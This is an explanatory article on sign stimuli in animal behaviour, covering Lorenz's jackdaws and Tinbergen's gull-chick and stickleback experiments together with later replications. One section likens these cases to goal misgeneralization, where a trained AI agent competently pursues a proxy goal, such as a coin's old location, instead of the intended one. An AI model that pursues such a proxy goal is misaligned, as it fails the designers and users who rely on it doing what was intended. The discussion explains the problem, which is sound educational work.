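# Sign stimuli and supernormal stimuli: evolved goals tied to perceptual cues

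## Cues, targets and responses

Many animals respond to a simple feature, such as a red patch, a rounded outline or a particular call. In nature, the feature usually marks something that matters to them, such as a parent, a rival, an egg or a predator, but they often still respond when it appears on something else. Biologists call such a feature a sign stimulus. They call an artificial version a supernormal stimulus if it triggers a stronger response than the natural one.

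Jackdaws, small crows that live in flocks, provide an early example. In *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described jackdaws that he had tamed but allowed to fly free. If he took one of them in his hand, the others attacked him furiously. To his astonishment, they also attacked when he happened to be carrying a wet black bathing suit. He then found that they would attack any living creature carrying something black, glistening and dangling, even a member of their own flock bringing in nest material of that description. Lorenz gave these trials one sentence and no counts, so his account does not show how much the gloss or the dangling mattered. Poor eyesight is an unlikely explanation, because jackdaws readily tell members of their flock apart.

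A cue is the perceptible feature that sets off a response. For these jackdaws, the cue is something black and glistening that dangles from a living creature, and the response is an attack. The selected target is the thing whose usual link to the cue explains why natural selection favoured the response. Here it is presumably a jackdaw in the grip of a predator. The bathing suit provided the cue without the selected target.

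Naming a response's selected target makes a claim about which things used to accompany the cue and what the response used to achieve, and such a claim can be wrong. The word "target" does not imply that evolution was aiming at anything. Jackdaws presumably differed, in partly inherited ways, in what provoked them to attack. In the past, a glistening black thing hanging from another animal was nearly always a jackdaw in trouble. If attacking at that sight sometimes freed a mate or a chick or drove a predator away, birds that attacked would have left more descendants than birds that did not. Biologists call the effect that kept a response in the population its function.

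Lorenz insisted that the function of an action does not show what the animal itself is after, and he thought that people had done "much serious harm" by confusing the two. His evidence was behaviour that stops before it fulfils its function. In early spring, a night heron sitting in a tree may suddenly tug at a twig, shake it once or twice, and go quiet again. These are the first movements of nest-building, but the bird seems satisfied without building a nest. Other actions break off just before they would have achieved anything. Lorenz concluded that animals perform such movements for their own sake. A heron that stops after one twig is probably not working towards a nest, but this does not show that it wanted to shake the twig.

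### Ethology

Lorenz's article condensed a 209-page paper he had published in German in 1935. That paper laid the foundations of ethology, the study of animal behaviour as a branch of biology. Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2024) trace its history in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour*. Lorenz kept animals, watched them for years, and wanted a discipline quite unlike the laboratory psychology of the American behaviourists. At a symposium in Leiden in November 1936 he met Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist gifted at analysis and experiment, and they developed the field together. In 1973 they shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Karl von Frisch, who had studied the senses and dances of bees.

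Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen judge that later work soon superseded most of the concepts in the 1935 paper, but that its observations have lasted. The "innate releasing mechanism", an unlearned filter in the nervous system, is a theory that Lorenz and Tinbergen proposed to explain observations such as jackdaws attacking a man with a bathing suit.

### Sign stimuli and releasers

Tinbergen (1948) carefully defined the terms in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* because a critic had confused them. Sign stimuli are the few parts of a situation that trigger an unlearned response. The animal ignores the rest, even when its sense organs detect it.

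An animal may be able to perceive a cue and still not use it in a particular response, a possibility Tinbergen admitted he had once overlooked. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females. When he offered them paper butterflies of many colours, they pursued every colour equally, and for a long time he believed the species was colour-blind. He then found that feeding males strongly preferred yellow and blue, which showed that they could see colour but did not rely on it in the courtship chase.

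Each cue is tied to a particular response rather than to an object, so an animal may use different cues for the same object from one moment to the next. A digger wasp that Tinbergen studied hunts honeybees to feed its larvae. A hunting wasp stops and hovers some 10 centimetres downwind of any moving thing of about the right size, even a stick on a thread. It then leaps to seize the object only if it smells of honeybee. When Tinbergen shook sticks in a tube with freshly killed bees, the wasps seized the sticks but did not sting them, probably because stinging requires a further cue from touch. Scent has no effect earlier in the hunt, when the wasp relies on sight. It flies past a hidden bee less than 5 centimetres away, although other tests showed that it can smell one from at least a metre.

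A response can also fail to occur when the target is in plain view but the cue is absent. Tinbergen cites an observation by Lorenz on domestic hens. A hen runs to rescue a chick that gives its distress call, even when the chick is behind a screen, but she does not respond to a chick she can see struggling under a glass dome, where she cannot hear it.

Lorenz used "releaser" only for a structure or movement that evolved to send sign stimuli to another animal, normally one of the same species. The ornithologist Austin Rand took the word to mean any part of an object that gives off the stimuli a bird responds to. Tinbergen replied that not everything that releases a response is a releaser. For example, a pike strikes at the silvery flash of a minnow, and also at a piece of tin on a fishing line. The flash is a sign stimulus but not a releaser, because minnows almost certainly did not evolve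 it to attract pike.

Lorenz had already recognized that selection can adjust only the pike's side of the match between a pike and its prey, since the pike has to rely on whatever features the prey happens to have. Between parent and young, selection can adjust both the signal and the response. Blue tit chicks, for example, have bright yellow marks at the corners of the mouth that prompt their parents to feed them, and gulls have a red spot on the bill at which their chicks peck. Such a signal can be very simple and still hardly ever be encountered by accident. A cue for prey is a compromise between simplicity and distinctiveness.

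By this standard, the bathing suit was certainly not a releaser, and the jackdaw's own plumage may not be one either, since nothing in Lorenz's account suggests that glossy black feathers evolved as a call for help. It takes an experiment to show that a feature sets off a response, and usually a comparison between species as well to show that it evolved to do so. Tinbergen's best example comes from cichlid fish. Of 13 species his colleagues studied in Leiden, only one trembles its tail during courtship, and only that species has an eye-like spot at the base of the tail.

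### What a dummy experiment can establish

To find out which features matter, ethologists present dummies, which are models that keep some features of the natural object and drop others. The British ornithologist David Lack offered territory-holding robins a tuft of red breast feathers and, separately, a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was still spotted brown. The robins attacked the tuft and ignored the stuffed bird. A human observer would have thought the stuffed bird looked much more like a robin, so guesses about the cue are unreliable without a test.

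The technique is simple, but Tinbergen spent half of his paper on how people misinterpret its results. Rand had watched song sparrows and catbirds remove droppings from the nest even though the nestlings had not displayed the ring of feathers around the vent that was supposed to prompt this. He inferred that the ring had no such role. Tinbergen objected that several cues usually work together, so a response may survive the loss of any one of them. As an analogy, he described a herring gull he had watched that lived for years with one leg, which did not show that a gull's second leg is useless.

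His diagram of the point amounts to a sum. Let *i* stand for the animal's internal readiness, *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ for the contributions of three cues, and *th* for the threshold that the total must reach. The animal responds when

*i* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ ≥ *th*.

In an invented example, an animal responds when its readiness and the values of the cues add up to at least 10. With a readiness of 5 and three cues worth 3 each, the total is 14. Removing one cue leaves 11, so the animal still responds, and the experimenter may think that the missing cue does nothing. In a less eager animal, with a readiness of 3, the total is 12 with all three cues but only 9 with two, so removing a cue stops the response and reveals its influence. Simple addition is an idealization, though Tinbergen had some evidence for it. Male graylings respond less to a white, gliding model than to a dark, fluttering one,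 and he could improve a white, gliding model equally well by painting it dark or by making it flutter.

An experimenter using dummies has to compare two situations that differ in the feature under test, and should choose animals that are moderately ready to respond. If a live animal still draws a stronger response than the best dummy, the dummy lacks some cue. An equally strong response doesn't show that the dummy has every cue, because a very eager animal may respond fully to almost anything. The animals also need rest between trials, since the effect of a strong dummy lingers and can make the next one seem more effective than it is. To find out whether a response is unlearned, the experimenter must raise young animals in isolation and test them in the same way.

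Lorenz's bathing suit was a dummy that he presented by accident. By these rules, it proved only that a jackdaw's shape, voice and feathers are not necessary for the attack. Those features may still contribute to it. The response may also have been learned, contrary to what Lorenz supposed, because his birds had lived in a flock and had seen him handle their companions.

### Goals that come from training

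Artificial neural networks can fail in a similar way. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights based on examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows.

In gradient training the adjustment goes like this. The training program runs the network on some examples and computes a number, the loss *L*, that is larger the worse the network did. It then works out, for each weight *w*, how *L* would change if that weight rose very slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

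*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. It does this for all the weights at once and repeats the process a great many times. For an agent that acts in a game or a simulated world, a score for what the agent achieves takes the place of the loss on examples, and the steps go towards a higher score.

The training distribution is the range of situations that training examples are drawn from and how often each kind occurs. Only behaviour in those situations affects the score. Suppose a designer wants an agent to fetch an object, and the object is in the same place throughout training. An agent that seeks the object and one that seeks the place will earn the same score. If training produces one and not the other, something besides the score must explain it, such as which habit is easier for the network to learn.

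Bengio and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a training failure in which a system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data but generalizes incorrectly to new data. Their example is an agent that kept going to the spot where a coin used to be. Such an agent may still be competent, able to cross an unfamiliar maze without a mistake but arriving at the wrong thing. The broader term "out-of-distribution failure" covers any failure at a system's intended function in conditions it did not meet in training, so it also includes losses of competence, such as running into the maze's walls. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen score, because it can occur even when the score rewarded exactly what the designer wanted.

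The jackdaws also remained competent, finding the man with the bathing suit and attacking him as effectively as they would have attacked a man with a jackdaw. The parallel is imperfect because we can judge an agent against its designer's intention, but jackdaws were shaped by selection, which has no intentions.

When a response follows the cue and misses the target, the goal can be described in several ways, and the jackdaws' attack on the bathing suit fits all of them. The birds may have been trying to save a companion and mistaken the suit for one. They may have been out to attack black dangling things, in which case they made no mistake. They may, as Lorenz held, have sought only the attack itself. One can also doubt that "goal" is the right word for any of this.

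Lorenz made one comparison that begins to separate them. When he seized a jackdaw that his tame jackdaw hated and had recently maltreated, the tame bird instantly attacked his hand. When he seized a young raven that his tame male raven disliked, the male flew to his shoulder and took the opportunity to peck the captive. Yet when the raven's own mate got tangled in some knitting, he furiously attacked the servant girl who was trying to free the mate. It mattered to the raven who was in trouble, but apparently not to the jackdaw, so it is harder to describe the jackdaw as coming to the aid of a friend. The comparison involves only one tame bird of each species, and the raven misjudged what the servant girl was doing.

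## Why gull chicks peck at a red spot

A herring gull chick hatches with open eyes and a coat of down, and it can walk, but it depends on its parents for all its food. The parents take turns foraging. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, describes how a returning gull parent crouches, stretches its neck towards the ground and gives a long, falling "mew" call. The chick peeps and pecks repeatedly at the adult's bill. The pecking prompts the adult to regurgitate food, which the chick takes from the ground or the bill.

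The adult's bill is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and chicks aim many of their pecks at the patch. This brings them into contact with the food, which the parent holds out between the tips of its bill (Tinbergen, 1955, *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, "Herring gull news"). Chicks presumably evolved to peck at the bill of a parent with food to give. The cue they use is harder to identify, because the patch is red but also contrasts with the yellow around it and sits near the end of a long, narrow, moving object.

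The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe ran the first test, which Tinbergen summarized in 1948. Goethe offered newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a naturally coloured bill and one whose red patch he had painted yellow to match the rest of the bill. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two incubator chicks that had never seen a parent favoured the red patch too, apparently by 115 pecks to 32. Goethe also noticed that chicks often peck at cherries and the red rubber soles of shoes.

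Tinbergen thought these tests proved the effect of the patch "beyond doubt", but he wanted someone to try other colours. Painting the patch yellow had removed both the red and the contrast between patch and bill. A black patch would restore the contrast without the red.

### The black patch and the corrected data

In 1947, Tinbergen presented wild chicks with cardboard gull heads that had yellow bills and patches of various colours, including red, black, blue and white. The chicks pecked more at the black patch than at the red one. He published this result in April 1948 in the Dutch magazine *De Levende Natuur*.

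In 1949 Tinbergen concluded that his method had been flawed, according to a 2009 article by the journalist John Whitfield for the *Nature* website, which Talpa quotes in *The red spot*. Tinbergen had presented the red patch much more often than any other, and the chicks had become used to it and stopped pecking.

An invented example shows how this could reverse a preference. Suppose a fresh chick pecks 10 times at a model with a red patch and 8 times at one with a black patch, and pecks 2 fewer times with each repeat of the same model. If the chick sees each model once, it pecks more at red. If it sees the red model four times, it pecks 10, 8, 6 and 4 times, an average of 7, which is below the 8 for black, so it appears to prefer black.

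Tinbergen repeated the experiment with equal presentations only for red and black. He found that the chicks preferred red and used the result to calculate a correction factor, which reduced the apparent appeal of the colours other than red when he applied it to the original data. He disclosed the correction at first, but in his books *The Study of Instinct* (1951) and *The Herring Gull's World* (1953) he omitted it and presented the figures as if they were the original observations.

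By 1955 the story had become even simpler. Tinbergen wrote that model experiments had shown that newly hatched chicks peck at all red objects within reach, and he cited his article of April 1948, in which black had drawn more pecks than red. He also printed a letter from Catharine Lobb, a ten-year-old who had heard him on the radio. Her family had met a tame young gull, just able to fly, on a coastal walk, and it had pecked very hard at a bright red scab on her little sister's knee. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* gives a textbook version that goes further than Tinbergen did. It calls the red dot "necessary" for the release of pecking, although Goethe's chicks had pecked dozens of times at a bill without one.

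When Tinbergen left Leiden for Oxford, some of his notes and models stayed behind. The biologist Carel ten Cate compared a summary of the original data with the later publications and found that the accounts differed on the experiment's outcome, timing and method. Machteld, a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls on a blog that students on his course suggested repeating the experiment.

In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways, using replicas of the original models. They first followed the original design, which showed the red-patched model more often than the others. Chicks again did not peck most at red, and their interest in the red model declined disproportionately. The researchers then showed all the models equally often, which Tinbergen later claimed to have done but had not. This time the chicks pecked most at the red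 patch, and the other models ranked in the same order as before.

Tinbergen's explanation was therefore right, and his corrected figures roughly matched what the full experiment would have shown, but he presented them as observations without having run that experiment. The replication also supports a more modest claim than the textbook's, that red is the most effective of the tested patch colours when chicks see all of them equally often. Its lead over black is so small that uneven presentation can reverse it.

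This preference may be partly learned. Ross-Smith points out that Tinbergen took his chicks from the nest once they had dried after hatching, so some may already have seen a parent or been fed. Pecking changes quickly with experience, and in later studies incubator-hatched chicks gave some results that differed from his. Goethe's results with two incubator chicks suggest that chicks can prefer the natural patch without such experience, but his test did not separate the effect of red from that of contrast.

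### The bill and the head

Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck altered other parts of the head and published the full series in 1950 as *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response in the Newly Hatched Herring Gull Chick*. The American zoologist Hailman compares their findings with his own in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962).

Herring gull chicks pecked as readily at a bill on a head of the wrong shape, or with no head at all, as at a bill on a normal head. The bill's colour and proportions did affect pecking, and a very long, thin bill drew more pecks than a normal one. A bill with a small bump also drew more pecks than a plain one. The shape of the tip made no difference to how much the chicks pecked, although they aimed at the tip as well as at the red spot and the corner where the bill meets the head. The position of a feature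 can therefore affect where a chick pecks, even when the feature does little to make it peck.

Hailman adapted the method for laughing gulls, a North American species without the red spot. In June 1959 he and his wife took chicks from their nests on an island in North Carolina and showed each one five flat cardboard heads in random order. They moved each model slightly in front of the chick for one minute and counted the pecks. The "standard" model was a simplified laughing gull head in profile.

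| What varied | Chicks | Mean pecks per minute |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 10 | standard 19.2; bill on a cock's head 14.2; bill with part of the head 7.4; bill alone 7.1; head alone 1.1 |
| The bill | 9 | pointed tip 26.9; standard 26.8; long and thin 20.7; rounded tip 10.1; short 10.0 |
| Species and detail | 9 | detailed laughing gull 23.3; standard 15.2; herring gull 5.9; ring-billed gull 4.3; detailed laughing gull with food 1.9 |

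The bill clearly attracted these chicks most, but the head added to its effect. The complete model drew 19.2 pecks a minute, whereas the bill alone and the head alone drew only 8.2 combined. Hailman took this to mean that the whole stimulus matters. The result is still compatible with Tinbergen's idea that separate cues add up towards a threshold. If a chick pecks only after reaching the threshold, much of the contribution of a part shown alone goes towards reaching it. When the parts appear together, the chick has to reach the threshold only once, so more of their combined contribution goes towards producing pecks.

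A few of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Chicks varied widely. In the first series, one pecked at the standard model 45 times and another only 5 times. The cock's head did not draw significantly fewer pecks than the standard, and the long, thin bill did not differ significantly from either the standard or the rounded one. Hailman left out chicks that ignored the first three models, because they might have been asleep or recently fed, so his averages describe only chicks that were willing to peck.

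The third series shows that colour and pattern matter to laughing gulls too, because the herring gull and ring-billed gull models had the same shape and both did poorly. When the chicks pecked at the herring gull model, they aimed at the tip of the bill and at the red spot, which their own parents do not have. White "food" in the bill did not encourage them to peck. It seemed to frighten them, and they often turned away and tried to hide in a corner of the box. Black-headed gull chicks pecked more when there was food on the bill, but in that experiment the food was red like the bill.

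Movement is harder to assess from these tests. Ross-Smith reports that Tinbergen and Perdeck, and later researchers, found that gull and tern chicks are attracted to long, slender, upright objects moved at eye level. Experimenters have therefore usually moved their models. Ross-Smith held hers about 2 centimetres in front of the chick and swung them through an arc of 5 centimetres every second. Keeping the movement constant allows a fair comparison of colours and shapes, but it doesn't show how much the movement itself contributes.

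### The red rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a long, thin, red rod with three white bands near the end than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The rod became one of the best-known examples of a supernormal stimulus. It had no head, no yellow and no spot, but it was red and slender, and its white bands gave it strong contrast, all features that had proved effective separately.

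Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod resembled the parent's bill as a chick sees it. A gull's bill is deep but narrow, so it looks fairly thick from the side but long and thin from the front, which is the view a chick has when it crouches beneath its parent. If they were right, the rod exaggerated the bill less than it seemed to people who pictured a gull in profile.

Ross-Smith tested the idea on lesser black-backed gulls, close relatives of the herring gull, on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. For part of the work, she collected eggs about to hatch so that the chicks would have no experience of being fed by a parent. She found little support for the viewing-angle explanation. She found some evidence that chicks respond to the rod because they prefer certain kinds of food, since they chose food items that were red, thin or white-striped like the rod. She could not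 rule out that the response is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works and has no function of its own.

Her inexperienced chicks also pecked at many kinds of objects. This fits a loose preference for several features better than it fits a search for one particular mark or for anything that looks like a gull.

### Brightness and contrast

When an experimenter paints one patch red and another green, the patches usually differ in brightness as well as colour. Delius and Thompson examined how much this matters in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* (1970). They placed chicks one to three days old, most of them herring gulls, in a grey arena with two glass panels at one end, lit from behind in different colours or at different brightnesses. A chick had five minutes to choose a panel by coming within 7 centimetres of it.

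In the first experiment, with four brightnesses of red against four of green, the chicks chose red in 49 of 64 trials. The second experiment used slightly different brightnesses and 168 trials. Chicks chose red in 58 to 65 per cent of trials, whatever its brightness. Their response to green varied much more with brightness. They chose one medium green in only 8 per cent of its trials, but chose the brightest and dimmest greens about as often as red. Their response to white also depended on brightness, and they chose the brightest white over red in 62 per cent of its trials.

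An experimenter who picked a medium green would therefore conclude that chicks strongly prefer red to green, whereas one who picked a very light or very dark green might find no preference. Delius and Thompson suspected that differences in brightness also explained a disagreement about blue, which some researchers had found as effective as red and others only mediocre. Red worked at every brightness they tried, but a ranking of painted patches reflects their brightness as well as their colour.

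Their chicks walked towards a large panel rather than pecking at a bill, so the percentages do not apply directly to begging. But Thompson had earlier found that preferences were similar in the two situations when the lights had equal energy, with red and blue ranked highest and green lowest. Delius and Thompson were puzzled that red attracted chicks from a distance, where the spot on a parent's bill is hard to see. The attraction to red may therefore extend beyond the feeding response that is supposed to explain it.

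The Arctic tern provides better evidence that contrast has an effect of its own. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that tern chicks pecked at red, blue and silver more than at orange, yellow, green, black or white. Yet they pecked more at a red beak with a black tip than at a plain red one, even though plain red is the natural colour in the breeding season. Adding a contrasting spot to a beak also increased pecking. Since black was one of the less attractive colours, the black tip probably worked by standing out against the red. The same effect would help explain why Tinbergen's gull chicks pecked so much at a black patch on a yellow bill.

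The tern chicks responded even more strongly when the model beak held a "fish". Arctic terns bring their young whole fish, mainly sandeels, and Quine and Cullen thought the chicks' strong response to blue might be an adaptation to this way of feeding. They doubted that every preference needs such an explanation. Sensitivity to movement, for example, is useful to an animal in many situations and may simply reflect how its eyes work in general.

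### The size of the spot

The size of the red spot varies from one gull to another. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that chicks pecked more at dummy heads with larger spots, when all the spots were within the natural size range. The researchers had also moved young between nests, and chicks reared by a mother with a large spot pecked more intensely, which suggests that experience had affected their begging.

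The effect did not appear when researchers altered the spots of living parents. For *Families on the spot* (2009), Morales, Alonso-Álvarez and colleagues caught one adult at each of 72 nests in a colony of yellow-legged gulls in north-western Spain. They used red nail polish to enlarge some birds' spots to 260 square millimetres, the largest size in the colony, and yellow polish to reduce others to 78, the smallest. Two days after the eggs hatched, they watched each family for five hours. Chicks pecked no more at parents with enlarged spots than at parents with reduced ones.

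Gulls did respond when their mate's spot was enlarged with paint, feeding the chicks about twice as often as gulls in the other groups. Morales and colleagues concluded that the spot is also a signal between mates, so selection by other adults, as well as the spot's effect on chicks, may have shaped its size and colour.

This extra food might have hidden an effect on the chicks, because well-fed gull chicks peck less. A living parent also gives chicks cues besides the spot. It moves, calls and bends down with a bill of the right shape, so changing the spot alone may make little difference. A dummy head offers fewer cues, so an effect of spot size is more likely to show.

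The evidence best supports the view that herring gull chicks respond to a combination of features: a slender shape, movement at about eye level, and a patch or bands that stand out from the rest of the object. Red strengthens the response more reliably than other colours do, but chicks also peck at a black patch or a plain yellow bill. Near a gull's nest, the object with most of these features is usually a parent's bill, so a chick that responds to them will normally find food without having to recognize a gull.

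## Do male sticklebacks attack anything red?

Red also features in Tinbergen's best-known experiments, which used a small fish called the three-spined stickleback. In spring, the male leaves the other fish, turns whitish-blue on the back and bright red on the throat and belly, and defends a territory against other males. He builds a nest there and entices females to spawn in it. Natural selection presumably favored attacking rivals because they might take the territory or the females.

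Teaching materials often present the red belly as the cue that determines whether a male attacks. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, states that a simple fish-shaped model triggers an attack if it has a red underside but not if it lacks one. The claim has been widely known since the 1950s. According to IntroPsych's *Classic Ethology*, many American psychologists first encountered ethology in 1952 through Tinbergen's *Scientific American* article on sticklebacks.

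### Red and silver models

Tinbergen summarized the experiments in 1948. He and his colleague Ter Pelkwijk had published the first of them in 1937. He used two series of models, each including dead sticklebacks and cruder imitations. The models in one series were red underneath, while those in the other were silver with a dark greenish-black back, like a female or a male outside the breeding season.

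In the first test, he put models into more than 20 occupied territories. He presented each model for a fixed time, in irregular order, with pauses between them. The owners attacked the red-bellied models "much more intensely" than the silver ones. Shape seemed to matter little, since even very lifelike models had little or no effect if they lacked red.

For the second test, he removed the owner of a territory and watched the neighboring male, who would normally move in at once. A red-bellied model in the empty territory delayed him noticeably, but a silver one made hardly any difference. Tinbergen thought that a male treats any fish with a red belly as a rival, which he attacks inside his own territory and flees from outside it.

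Males responded to posture as well as colour. In a dispute at a boundary, a male often stands almost vertically with his head down and his side towards his rival, and jerks his snout into the ground. Tinbergen found that a model held in this posture, whether red or silver, had more influence than the same model held level. He also captured territory owners and put them back in their territories inside glass tubes. An owner in a wide tube, who had room to take up the threat posture, intimidated his neighbour much more than one in a narrow tube, who had to stay level.

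Posture could change a male's response to a model from attack to courtship. Males fought a model that Tinbergen held head down, but when he held the same model head up, like a female ready to spawn, they led it towards the nest. They also courted a dead tench held in the female's posture. A swollen belly strengthened courtship so much that males courted other males that Tinbergen had overfed.

Tinbergen also tested a nesting male that had grown up without ever seeing another stickleback. It responded to the red belly, the two postures and the swollen belly as the other males did. This suggests that males don't need to learn from rivals to respond to red, but the result comes from one fish. That fish may also have seen its own reflection in the glass, and male sticklebacks threaten their mirror images.

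Tinbergen's summary gives no bite counts, number of males tested, measure of variation among them, or significance tests. The red models could have drawn twice as many bites as the silver ones or twenty times as many, and a few unusually aggressive males could account for most of the difference. Like Goethe's test with gull chicks, the comparison also doesn't separate hue from brightness and contrast, because a red belly differs from a silver one in all three.

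### Robins and a mail van

Tinbergen saw "surprising parallels" between his sticklebacks and the robins that attacked Lack's tuft of red feathers. The tuft is stronger evidence for the role of colour than the fish models are, because it had neither the shape nor the posture of a robin. But robins of both sexes have red breasts, so a robin can't use the colour to identify an intruder's sex, whereas in most stickleback populations red marks a breeding male.

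Robins can also settle a dispute without seeing red. In May 1937, Lack heard a newcomer start to sing in another male's territory. The owner answered from a distance, then came closer and answered again, until he was singing violently from behind thick bushes about 15 yards away. The newcomer fled without ever seeing the owner.

In a famous anecdote, Tinbergen recalled that when a red mail van drove past his laboratory, the male sticklebacks in the tanks along the window rushed towards the glass. If the colour caused this, red can attract a male even on something that looks nothing like a fish. However, any large moving object might have excited the fish, so a fair test would have needed vans of other colours. Rushing towards the glass also does not show that the males were trying to attack.

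### Tests that did not find the expected preference

Herz, Peeke and Wyers (1969), in *Waning of the aggressive response to male models in the three-spined stickleback*, gave territorial males crude wooden models that differed only in the amount of red on the front of the underside. They presented each model for two minutes a day over 12 days. The amount of red had no significant effect on how much the males attacked. The males bit the models a lot at first but very little by the end.

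That decline would have made an effect of colour harder to detect. Suppose that more red increases biting by a quarter. On the first day, a male that bites a model with little red 40 times will bite a redder one 50 times. If his interest has fallen by nine-tenths by the last day, he will bite them 4 and 5 times, and chance can easily hide a difference of one bite. The experiment also varied the amount of red, and if a small patch is enough to set off an attack, enlarging it may add nothing. The result therefore counts against the idea that more red means more attacks, but it does not rule out an effect of having some red rather than none.

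Rowland (1982), in *The Effects of Male Nuptial Coloration On Stickleback Aggression*, found the opposite preference from Tinbergen's. He presented territorial males with dummies with and without red undersides, both together and one at a time. Overall, the males bit the dummy without red more. They showed the same tendency when the dummies were presented separately, so they probably weren't biting the dull one merely to avoid a red one beside it.

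Tinbergen's rule about territory cannot explain the result either, because males sometimes did not favour the red dummy as a target even inside their own territories, where the rule predicts attack. Rowland's males varied considerably in how often they attacked. They attacked more once they had eggs in the nest, but their tendency to bite the dull dummy more than the red one did not appear to change.

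Some of the disagreement may come from differences between fish. *Carotenoids‐based reddish pelvic spines in nonreproducing female and male sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)* (2021) cites earlier researchers who argued that individuals and populations vary in how they respond to dummies. If so, careful experimenters could get different results from fish caught in different places.

A field experiment with 3D-printed models supports the same conclusion. The experimenters put red-throated and black models into the territories of nesting males in two lakes, one with red males and the other with black males. Each type of model drew more attacks in the lake where the resident males were that colour. Responses also varied with depth within each lake, which suggests that underwater light affects how males respond to a colour.

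These results support Tinbergen's view that males use colour to respond to rivals, but not a universal rule to attack red. The colour males treat as a rival's seems to depend on what rivals look like locally. The experiment does not show whether the males had learned their responses or the populations had evolved different ones.

### A colour that provokes and intimidates

Rowland suggested that a male's red belly indicates his social and physiological status. This would explain why red can provoke other males to attack him or intimidate them into avoiding him, and can also make him more attractive to females.

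Males have good reason to be intimidated by red only if redder males are more dangerous, and there is evidence that they are. Yong, Lee and McKinnon (2018), in *Variation in female aggression in 2 three-spined stickleback populations*, cite repeated findings that redder males attack a standard opponent more, and that they dominate more often in contests between two fish. A male that holds back from a very red intruder may therefore avoid a fight he would probably lose. Wright, Yong and colleagues (2016), in *Male red throat coloration, pelvic spine coloration, and courtship behaviours*, found that males with redder throats also courted females more vigorously.

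If a red belly provokes a male to bite more but also intimidates him into biting less, the number of bites shows only the net effect. The invented figures below list the two effects separately and assume that a male always bites a dull dummy 20 times.

| Situation (invented) | Bites at dull dummy | Added by provocation | Removed by intimidation | Bites at red dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of his territory | 20 | 12 | 4 | 28 |
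| Edge of his territory | 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Edge, with a very bright rival | 20 | 15 | 23 | 12 |

The male bites the red dummy more in the first case, equally in the second and less in the third. An experimenter who saw only the second case might conclude that he does not notice red, although it strongly provokes and intimidates him. The third case shows that a brighter rival can provoke a male more and still receive fewer bites, if the intimidation grows faster than the provocation.

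The stage of the nest can affect a male's attacks in more than one way. Eggs might make him less easily intimidated, which would shift his bites towards the red dummy. They might also make him more aggressive towards every intruder. If they doubled his bites in the third case, he would bite the dull dummy 40 times and the red one 24 times, so his preference would stay the same. Rowland's result fits this second possibility better.

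Rowland also found no apparent relation between a male's attack rate and which dummy he bit more. If intimidation made males prefer the dull dummy, one might expect this preference mainly in timid males that rarely attack. The finding doesn't support the intimidation proposal, but it doesn't refute it either, since a male may attack rarely because he is placid rather than afraid.

More generally, two opposed effects of unknown size can explain any number of bites after the fact. To test the idea, an experimenter has to measure intimidation separately, for example by how long a male takes to approach or how far away he stays. Tinbergen's test with the empty territory came close to this, because it measured how long a neighbour hesitated rather than how often he bit. Red made him hesitate, which is good evidence that it can deter a male. But the neighbour was trying to enter another male's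 territory, so the test doesn't show how strongly red deters a male defending his own.

In a few North American streams, many female sticklebacks also have red throats. Yong and colleagues tested females from two of these populations, 23 from a river in British Columbia and 20 from a creek in California. They kept each female alone for 42 hours and then lowered a duller female into her tank in a transparent chamber. Redder females did not bite at the intruder more in either population, and an earlier study had not found them to be more dominant. A red throat in these streams therefore does not show that a fish is male, or that a female is especially aggressive. A male there that attacked every red throat would often attack potential mates, but Yong and colleagues did not test how males respond to these females.

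Sticklebacks can also use details much finer than a red patch. *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition* (2025) reports that they can recognize fish they know by their faces. A territorial male could in principle treat a familiar neighbour differently from a stranger with an equally red belly. Tinbergen described something similar in the shell parakeet, whose males have a blue patch above the bill where females have a brown one. If an experimenter paints a female's patch blue, males attack her, but her own mate accepts her as soon as he hears her voice.

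Red affects sticklebacks' behavior, but the evidence does not support treating it as the sole trigger for attack. It affected how Tinbergen's males attacked and whether they entered an empty territory, and his females followed only the red models. Rowland's males also distinguished a red dummy from a dull one, but they bit the dull one more. Males also attack fish without red, they respond to an intruder's posture, and a red belly may make them attack less.

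## The innate releasing mechanism and the fixed action pattern

A male stickleback that repeatedly bites a wooden dummy on the first day may hardly touch the same dummy on the twelfth. Lorenz inferred from such variation that a response depends on something inside the animal as well as on the cue. In the 1930s and 1940s, he and Tinbergen developed a model of this internal factor that many textbooks still teach. Beer (1963), in *Ethology*, described the model for students when ethologists had already begun to criticize it.

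### From drive to movement

In the model, every instinctive act has its own supply of energy, which builds up while the animal is not performing the act. Lorenz called this reaction-specific energy, and other writers usually called it a drive. When enough has built up, the animal starts to search. The American ornithologist Wallace Craig had named this flexible phase appetitive behaviour. A hungry hawk, for example, flies over the countryside until it sees prey, then adjusts its chase to how the prey tries to escape.

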